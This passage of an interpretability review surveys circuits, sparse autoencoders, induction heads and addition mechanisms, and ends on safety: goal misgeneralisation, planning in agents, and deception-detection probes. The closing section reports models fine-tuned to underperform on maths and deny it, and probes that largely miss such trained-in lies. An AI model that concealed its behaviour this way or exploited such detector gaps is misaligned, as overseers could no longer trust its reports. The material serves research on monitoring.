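Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacement signals, which make the circuit's components work under conditions that don't occur in the intact model. They tested this on 100 misranked pairs by restoring the original signals at some of the connections outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections that reversed the ranking, and in 60 of these they needed to restore only about 5% of the groups of connections. They tried up to 50 sets per pair, which makes a chance reversal more likely, but a set counted only if it also reversed the ranking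 on prompts they had not used in the search.

Geng and colleagues judge circuits by behaviour, so their study does not show how often faithfulness misses the true mechanism. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism. In an InterpBench network that reverses its input, the known circuit matched 97.8% of the full network's answers, while the 30 different circuits of the same size that EAP-IG returned averaged 100%. Some of these may differ from the known circuit only in connections that hardly matter, since the researchers had to expand the known circuit's 14 listed connections to 177 to run it in their test. Still, choosing by behaviour would favour the discovered circuits over the one planted in training.

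### Scoring sparse autoencoders on board games

Circuit methods look for the components that matter, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Spies and colleagues used on maze-solving networks, look for the features those components represent. An SAE rebuilds an activation x as a sum of a few learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. There are usually many more features than dimensions, but training penalises both reconstruction error and total activity, so most fᵢ are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something a person can recognise, but training does not guarantee this, and ordinary text has no list of correct features to compare against.

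Board games provide such a list. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on activations from Othello-GPT and more than 500 on activations from a similar chess network. They took the activations after the sixth layer, where the board can be recovered accurately with linear probes. Chess has 768 basic properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. They added strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

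They scored the SAEs in two ways. The first, *coverage*, measures whether each property has a feature of its own. For every property, they found the feature that detected it best, then averaged these features' F1 scores. F1 combines precision (how often the property is present when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the property is present).

Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 200 of 1,000 positions. A feature is active in 100 positions, and the knight is there in 96 of them. Its precision is 0.96, its recall is 0.48, and its F1 is

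2 × 0.96 × 0.48 / (0.96 + 0.48) = 0.64

*Board reconstruction* allows several features to detect a property together. Using 1,000 games, the researchers find all features that detect a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predict that the property is present whenever any of these features is active, and compute the F1 score of the whole predicted board. The knight feature above would be useful here, because other features could cover the positions it misses. A feature for a common arrangement of several pieces would also be useful, even though it may miss too many positions to detect any one piece well by itself.

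Karvonen and colleagues found features that met the 0.95 standard for a knight on f3, and others for more general patterns, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. But many features reflected only surface properties of the input, such as the presence of a particular token. They also used the scores to compare training methods. A new method that gradually changes the penalty on activity did about as well as an existing design that needs more computation.

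Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on which properties the researchers chose to list. In Othello-GPT, for example, a feature for "mine" on a particular square would detect black discs there poorly, even though it matches the network's own representation. A low score can therefore mean that the SAE failed or that the list was wrong.

SAEs did not do well in the language models that Mueller and colleagues tested. For multiple-choice science questions, they hypothesised that a model first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. They selected the parts of an activation that best held the letter, swapped them between prompts, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. In Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, the answer changed as predicted 82% of the time when they selected ordinary coordinates of the activation and 70% of the time with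 SAE features. A method that learns its directions from the hypothesis reached 88%. The model's true algorithm is unknown, so this measures how useful the features are for one proposed explanation.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar brackets

Many analyses in earlier sections simplify a network before explaining it, for example by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

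One study trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. After "{ [", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]", because "[" is the most recent bracket still open. The networks seem to predict the closing bracket in two steps. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to attend to the most recent open bracket.

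The researchers simplified the queries and keys in the second layer, either by projecting them onto a few directions or by replacing each with the nearest of a small number of typical vectors. With only four dimensions, the simplified network gave nearly the same answers as the original on arrangements of brackets seen in training. On new arrangements, the original was almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. On strings nested more than ten deep, the original was right about 75% of the time, and a simplified network with eight dimensions failed at some depths the original could handle.

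Friedman and colleagues think the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. Knowing whether the depth is odd or even may be enough for most familiar strings. Someone who studied only the simplified version would conclude that the network had learned a cruder rule than it had.

The second layer usually puts almost all of its attention on one bracket, so in another simplification the researchers made it attend only to that bracket. The simplified model matched the original on everything except the deeper strings, where it did slightly better than the original. On those strings, the original sometimes paid the most attention to the correct bracket but still gave the wrong answer because too much of its attention went elsewhere. A plot of only where each head attends most would not show this. Friedman and colleagues also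 cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's attention weights without changing its predictions, so an attention pattern alone can suggest the wrong explanation.

They repeated the experiment with four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

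The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement with the original network on these words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. This head behaved like an induction head, so the simplification lost part of a copying mechanism that the network relied on even more in unfamiliar code.

Researchers can rule out this problem for modular addition by running the network on every possible input, but with brackets or code they can only test a sample. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied inputs might narrow the gap between it and the network. However, a feature that accounts for little of the variation could still be left out, even if the network needs it for unusual cases.

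## Whether the mechanisms recur in ordinary language

A language model can resemble a network studied on a synthetic task in three ways. It may solve a similar problem (behaviour), follow the same steps (algorithm), or contain a part that has the same function (component). One similarity does not guarantee the others. For example, two networks can both add numbers but use different steps, and two models can contain the same kind of attention head but rely on it to different degrees.

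### Induction heads

The induction circuit is the clearest case of a component that recurs. Researchers first identified it in two-layer, attention-only networks. To understand large language models, Olsson and colleagues then tracked 34 transformers of various sizes through training. They proposed that induction heads carry out most in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the weights.

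"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed no such rise. When the researchers changed the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form them, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier.

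In small attention-only networks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models, but they showed that some induction heads in those models do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head matched words across English, French and German. Another matched lines of text that shared a pattern, so at "January bird" it attended mainly to "April fish". It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the matching pattern.

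#### How much they explain

In-context learning can also mean few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function-vector" heads, whose output represents the task, in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They found that which heads matter depends on which meaning of in-context learning is used.

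To find function-vector heads, researchers gave a model examples of a task, such as naming capitals, with the answers shuffled. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on examples with the correct answers. If this raised the probability of the right answer, the head was carrying information about the task.

Some heads score highly on both measures, so the researchers removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew.

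The smallest model depended about equally on both kinds of head for few-shot learning. Extrapolating from that model alone would therefore have overestimated the role of induction heads in larger models.

Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that models need induction, the simpler mechanism, to learn the function-vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by discouraging copying during training. When a pair of consecutive tokens recurred in a text, they did not train the model to predict the second token. This excluded 31.7% of tokens as prediction targets.

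After 5,000 training steps, a billion-parameter model trained with certain tokens left out continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from does not by itself explain the first model's poor copying.

By the end of training, the model that copied less averaged 19.5% on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as translation, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the researchers excluded the correct answer from the examples, the model that copied less scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%, so the ordinary model had evidently gained some of its accuracy by copying answers. Models can therefore learn such tasks without the usual sudden rise of induction heads. However, weaker induction heads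 remained, and the experiment does not rule out that they helped.

The training method also affects how much a model relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares an ordinary 36-layer model with one that started with four layers and grew by copying them. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Removing many induction heads damaged few-shot learning more in the grown model than in the ordinary one, although function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads in both.

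The component therefore transfers well from tiny networks to large ones, but the tiny networks were a poor guide to how much of few-shot learning it explains.

### Adding two numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly, respectively.

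The models' activations for a number fit a shape that the researchers call a generalised helix, made up of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a straight line. For a number a, the activation is approximately

h_a = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a fitted matrix. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 all fall on the same point.

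To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the new number's activation with a helix approximation of the original number's activation. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activation and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. Helices that encode the sum a + b also fit the activations at the equals sign, where the model produces the answer.

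The toy network that added modulo 113 also used circles, but with periods of about 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2, which are unrelated to decimal digits. The language models use periods that suit ordinary numbers, such as 10, which identifies the last digit, and 2, which separates odd numbers from even ones.

The steps in between are less certain. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9–14 move information about the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14–18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, but they could not isolate how the MLPs combine the two numbers. That step distinguishes the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, so the evidence for a shared representation is stronger than the evidence for a shared algorithm.

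#### A lookup table for the last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path approximates the answer. Another finds its last digit, using a feature that responds to inputs ending in 6 and 9 and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Together, the two paths produce 95.

The feature works like one entry in a lookup table. Adding last digits is addition modulo 10, so a table of digit pairs and a rotation around a ten-point circle give the same result. In both accounts, the model handles the last digit separately from the size of the answer, but they describe the combining step differently.

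*Pre-Trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reports a similar split, in which MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention layers mainly compute the modular part. Kantamneni and Tegmark, by contrast, found that MLPs contributed most to computing the sum in GPT-J. Models may therefore share a representation of numbers but use different components to add them.

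### Six months after August

Questions about months are more like the toy task than ordinary addition is, because the months repeat after December. Language models also represent the months as a ring, so one might expect a model to find the month six months after August by moving six places around it.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 to February. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours of the day.

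The researchers identified the directions that hold the sum and swapped their contents between prompts. When they copied from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from a question about months into a sum, it tended to answer "14". Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them into a sum produced different numbers, so the model still had the full sum at this stage.

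Copying from months to sums produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The extra 100 makes sense if the model stores the sum on circles. The periods the researchers could reliably recover (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point of every circle.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of this work by the interpretability company involved in it, explains how the model can add numbers on several circles at once:

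| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum on this circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

These circles alone cannot distinguish 4 from 14, 24 and so on, and the larger circles narrow down the answer. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that perform this addition in all the tasks. They form separate groups for different periods.

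The ring of months was present at the month's name in the prompt, but a probe could not reliably find it at the final position until layers 22–25, after the model had combined the two inputs. This is another case where a clear geometric pattern does not show how the model computes its answer.

The researchers could also change the month the model named by moving its activations around circles they had found using only ordinary addition. But they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), which also studies Llama-3.1-8B on the months task, reports that fine-tuning sharpened circles already present in layer 18.

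Llama-3.1-8B got 82% of the month questions right when the offset was at most 12. Its mistakes often came from converting the sum to a month. When it got a question such as "twenty months after October" wrong, copying the activations into an addition problem still produced the correct total 63% of the time.

Work on toy networks trained on modular addition correctly suggested that circles would be important in Llama, but Llama uses a different algorithm for the most similar real task. A network trained only on modular addition never learns ordinary addition, so it can't reuse it as Llama can. Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama could not do explicit modular arithmetic with moduli of 7, 12 or 24.

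### Two-hop questions

Synthetic data can make a model look less capable than it is at answering two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. Small networks trained on invented facts often failed to combine facts they had practised only separately. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) tested whether large language models have the same problem. They fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked two-hop questions about them.

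The models failed to combine two invented facts when they had to answer without writing out the intermediate step. But they could succeed when one of the facts was real and came from their original training. The failure therefore did not mean that the models could not reason silently in two steps.

The difference could arise because the model needs a second copy of each fact in its upper layers, the same requirement that limited the small networks. Ordinary text presents real facts in many contexts, which makes training more likely to store them where the model can use them. A few invented sentences during fine-tuning may not have this effect.

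Anthropic has traced an example in which both facts are real. When its model Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The small networks use the same algorithm, finding the bridge between two facts and using it to retrieve the answer, but the example does not show that Claude and the small networks store facts in the same way.

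Real facts also have a disadvantage, because a model may have seen Dallas and Austin together so often that it can answer without identifying the state. Invented facts rule out such shortcuts but may also remove the conditions the model needs to reason. Balesni and colleagues partly avoid both problems by mixing invented and real facts.

### Which box contains the coin

Language models also have to keep track of the things a text describes. In a simple test called entity binding, a model might be told that the coin is in box A and the lamp is in box B, then asked what box A contains. This is easier than tracking an Othello board because the contents never change, so the model only has to retrieve the right pairing.

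Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found with one kind of prompt also works with another. Their four tasks were entity binding, indirect object identification, addition, and completing a repeated sequence. They wrote 32 variants, which differed in sentence structure, complexity or subject matter. For example, one variant of entity binding asked about the first object in the prompt and another about the eighth.

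Researchers searched for a circuit separately for each variant of a task in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of connections. They then tested each circuit on the task's other variants. A circuit counted as transferring if it did about as well on the new variant as the circuit found for that variant.

| Task | Both circuits transferred | Only one transferred | Neither transferred |
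|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Completing repeated sequences, which an induction circuit can do, was the only task in which circuits always transferred both ways. This agrees with the other evidence that induction is unusually general. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall totals mostly reflect that task.

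In Qwen, the circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for objects further apart in the prompt overlapped less and transferred less well. This gradual change could mean the model relies on several mechanisms to different degrees at different positions. Rai and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that found three interacting mechanisms for this task, whereas an earlier study had found a single circuit.

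When only one circuit transferred, it may have included the other variant's mechanism as well as its own. For example, in Llama a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but the circuit for adding two did not work for three. Even when neither circuit transferred, their median overlap was 0.45, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. For circuits of equal size, this means that they share about 62% of their connections.

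Some failures may also come from the search methods, which do not always recover the known circuits in test networks. But the results still show a risk in using templates, which are sets of prompts that share a fixed sentence and differ in only a few words. A circuit found with one template may explain how the model handles that template rather than how it performs the task.

Mixing several templates in one dataset does not solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with entity binding, the search returned a single circuit for Llama, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. But the circuit found using only addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit found using only entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from its high scores.

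The researchers therefore grouped prompts by the connections that mattered for each one before searching for circuits. This largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the remaining pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping.

### Straighter paths in stories, grids and questions

A geometric pattern can also recur without a shared algorithm. Hosseini and colleagues, who found that the activations' path straightens over long grid walks, made the same measurement on several kinds of ordinary text:

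| Text | Comparison | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative passages | Original or shuffled words | Straighter for the original |
| Grid walks | Long or short context | Straighter with a long context |
| Capitals of countries | More or fewer examples | Straighter over the formatting, unchanged over the answer |
| Riddles | Eighth or first example | Straighter over the list of choices, less straight over the answer |

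On the grid, straighter paths correlated with higher scores for valid neighbours at 0.99, but across only five context lengths. Stories and grid walks both require continuing a sequence, whereas the answer to a riddle or a question about capitals depends on a relation between separate parts of the prompt. The results suggest that a grid walk is a better model of continuing text than of answering questions.

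The researchers changed the word order for stories but the length of the context for grids. A straighter path in both cases therefore need not have the same cause.

### A small network or a narrow set of prompts

Researchers who want to understand one ability can train a small network on it or study a real language model on a narrow set of prompts. A small network gives them control over the data and training, but any mechanism they find in the real model does exist in the system they care about. This matters because the two can differ. On the months task, Llama did not use the toy network's algorithm.

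Studying a real model still requires generalising, but from a narrow set of prompts to other prompts rather than from a small network to other networks. Rai and colleagues' results show that generalising across prompts can fail even when the task and the model stay the same.

The two approaches work well together when the small network supplies a specific hypothesis and researchers test it against alternatives in the real model. Feucht and colleagues did this with modular addition. Earlier work let them recognise the circles, but they also designed a test that could show the model was doing ordinary addition.

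#### Deciding whether two mechanisms are the same

Before claiming that a mechanism generalises, researchers have to say in what respect. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms in different models may correspond:

- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they form at a similar point in training.
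- **Position:** they occur at a similar depth in the network.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to a similar region or structure in the weights or activations.

Trott considers induction heads promising because they meet several of these criteria. They do the same job in models of many sizes, form in a similar way during training, and work with previous-token heads. By these criteria, the toy network and the language models that add numbers share a circular configuration, but researchers have not established that their components interact in the same way.

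To try out the proposal, Trott studied previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine models of each size trained from different random starting weights. Trott measured each head's attention to the preceding token in ordinary English stories, at 16 points during training.

The heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. In larger models, the heads tended to appear earlier and reach higher scores. Their depth in the network varied more, so a head's depth in one model is a less reliable guide to its depth in another.

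This is a favourable test because all the models had similar architectures and the same training data. Trott also notes that attention to the previous token does not by itself show what a head does with the information. The study therefore supports generalising about when these heads form across closely related models, but it is weaker evidence about whether they play the same role in very different ones.

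#### Tasks in between

Some researchers use tasks that are closer to ordinary language but still have exact answers. *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025) is a synthetic dataset for translating English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. A model has to identify what the user wants, match the words to the right table and columns, and write a valid query. The requests range from simple to complex, and the researchers trained models with 33 million to 1 billion parameters on them.

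Because the data come from known rules, researchers can check each part of the query and add one complication at a time. They can also see whether the model still uses a circuit for a simple request when the request becomes more complex. However, the English requests are generated too, so a circuit may still depend on their wording. Testing the circuit on requests that people wrote would show whether it does.

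## What synthetic tasks have shown about safety-relevant behaviour

Safety researchers want to know which goals an AI system pursues, whether it plans ahead, and whether it deceives people. They can study goals and planning in artificial worlds, where they are able to move the goal and watch every step. Deception is harder to study this way because whether a model is lying depends on what it believes, which the experimenter's rules don't determine.

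### Agents that go to the wrong place

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded an agent for steering a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still moved skilfully through the maze but went to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this kind of test to a 2019 proposal by Hubinger.

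In every training maze, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" earned the same reward, so the reward could not teach the agent which one its designers meant. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. To separate this from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

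p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first probability treats the path as the pursuit of some reward R, and the second treats it as the output of some fixed rule d with no goal. The weights η represent how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. The researchers calculated these quantities explicitly only in a simple grid world.

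They found similar failures in three other games:

- **CoinRun:** the agent learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end.
- **Lines and gems:** the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.
- **Keys and chests:** only opening chests earned a reward, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agent often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests.

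In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large. Varying the training levels also requires designers to know which features to vary, which is easy for a coin but much harder for a general-purpose assistant.

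An agent's behaviour is often consistent with several goals. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the first explanation. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces the preference for colour over shape in a simpler 5-by-5 maze, but notes that even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out.

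### Finding the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent had 3.5 million parameters and was trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in a 5-by-5 region in the upper right corner.

The researchers tested the agent on 5,000 mazes in which the path forked, with one route leading to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance.

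The network is convolutional, so it stores its activations in grids, called channels, that line up with the picture of the maze. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with ones from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%, so the channels mainly carry the cheese's location but also have some other effect.

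Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. The researchers measured control by the typical probability of each move along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese gave more control than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track its location. Squares far from the route to the upper right corner were harder to target.

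The researchers clearly found a target inside the network and changed it, but that target was the cheese, the goal the designers intended. They did not identify the circuit that sends the agent to the corner, which a safety researcher would most want to find.

### Plans in a Sokoban-playing network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Several studies have examined a recurrent network called DRC, which learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of the rules. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each layer's state has a position for every square of the board.

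Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent itself would enter the square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, but they did far better than probes given the board directly as input. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate.

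They then edited the plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the network's state to mark the short route as "never" and point the way into the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
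| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar edits to a DRC network with 1.29 million parameters, using difficult levels from a standard collection. Their probe predicted the directions of box moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. Edits changed a box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time. The success rate was 82.5% by a looser measure, which required only that an edit could produce any one of the three alternative directions without obviously trapping the box. Edits to the agent's own direction worked much less often, 7.1% and 20.7% by the same measures, so the plan seems to consist mainly of box moves.

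The agent also sometimes walked in circles before making an irreversible push. The plan read by the probe changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times, which suggests that the agent was gaining time to compute.

#### How the plan grows

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* distinguishes having a plan from searching, which means comparing several plans and choosing the best. Taufeeque and colleagues found no record in the network of how good each plan was, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this sense. Bush and colleagues thought the network's behaviour resembled a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

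A later study of the weights explains more of the mechanism. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that single channels hold the plan, so probes are unnecessary. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. In simplified form, this is how a plan grows along a corridor, with the box at B and the target at T:

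```
             square:   1    2    3    4    5
start                  B→   .    .    →    T
after one update       B→   →    →    →    T
```

The network marks one move at the box and another next to the target, and its weights then extend the path from both ends until they meet. Walls add negative values that spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route form. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Whether this is search depends on whether a path's strength counts as an evaluation of it.

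The researchers labelled 59 of the network's 96 channels as holding paths. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels. Based on this account, the researchers also made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, which allowed the network to solve a 40-by-40 level even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

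#### What separates these agents from language models

The DRC network's state is laid out like the board, so researchers knew where to look for each part of the plan. They could also list everything a plan might contain, since each square has only a few possible moves. A language model planning an argument or a long software task has no such layout, and nobody has a complete list of the steps it might consider. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a non-recurrent network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

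The closest comparison in this literature is the transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained, which finds a path through a tree by working backward from the goal. It has the same kind of architecture as language models, but its goal is written in the prompt.

Reading an agent's plan is also different from knowing the goal behind it, since a maze agent could have a good plan for reaching the wrong corner.

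### Detecting lies with probes

The first lie-detection probes were trained on simple statements. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such probes could fail on changes as basic as adding "not". The probes may have learned something that correlated with truth in the training statements.

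In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research used instructed lies to train a probe to detect deception. They told Llama-3.3-70B to be either honest or deceptive, then gave it the opening of a true fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe read the model's activations on only these words, which were the same in both cases, so it had to use whatever the model carried forward from the instruction rather than spot the word "deceptive". They then tested the probe on more realistic situations, including role-play in which a character has a reason to lie and a scenario about concealing insider trading.

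They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found that the published code mistakenly set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive role-play replies.

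That would still be a useful signal, but a 1% false-alarm rate is high if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive. The probe would catch about 73 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar problem with agents that use tools. Its probe for falsified information ranked deceptive cases above honest ones 97.9% of the time. But it caught only 56.8% of them when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The agent was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash processing the same transcripts. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in the transcript, not the agent's own intention.

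#### Lies from training

A dangerous model might lie because of its training, even when its prompt doesn't tell it to. To test this, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 versions with hidden behaviours. One kind underperformed on maths questions in English and denied it. Another believed that the user was a woman and used this in its answers, but denied knowing it. The researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

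The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed lies | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe still ranked a lie above an honest reply 75% of the time, down from 91%, so part of the problem was that its old threshold for flagging lies no longer suited the new cases.

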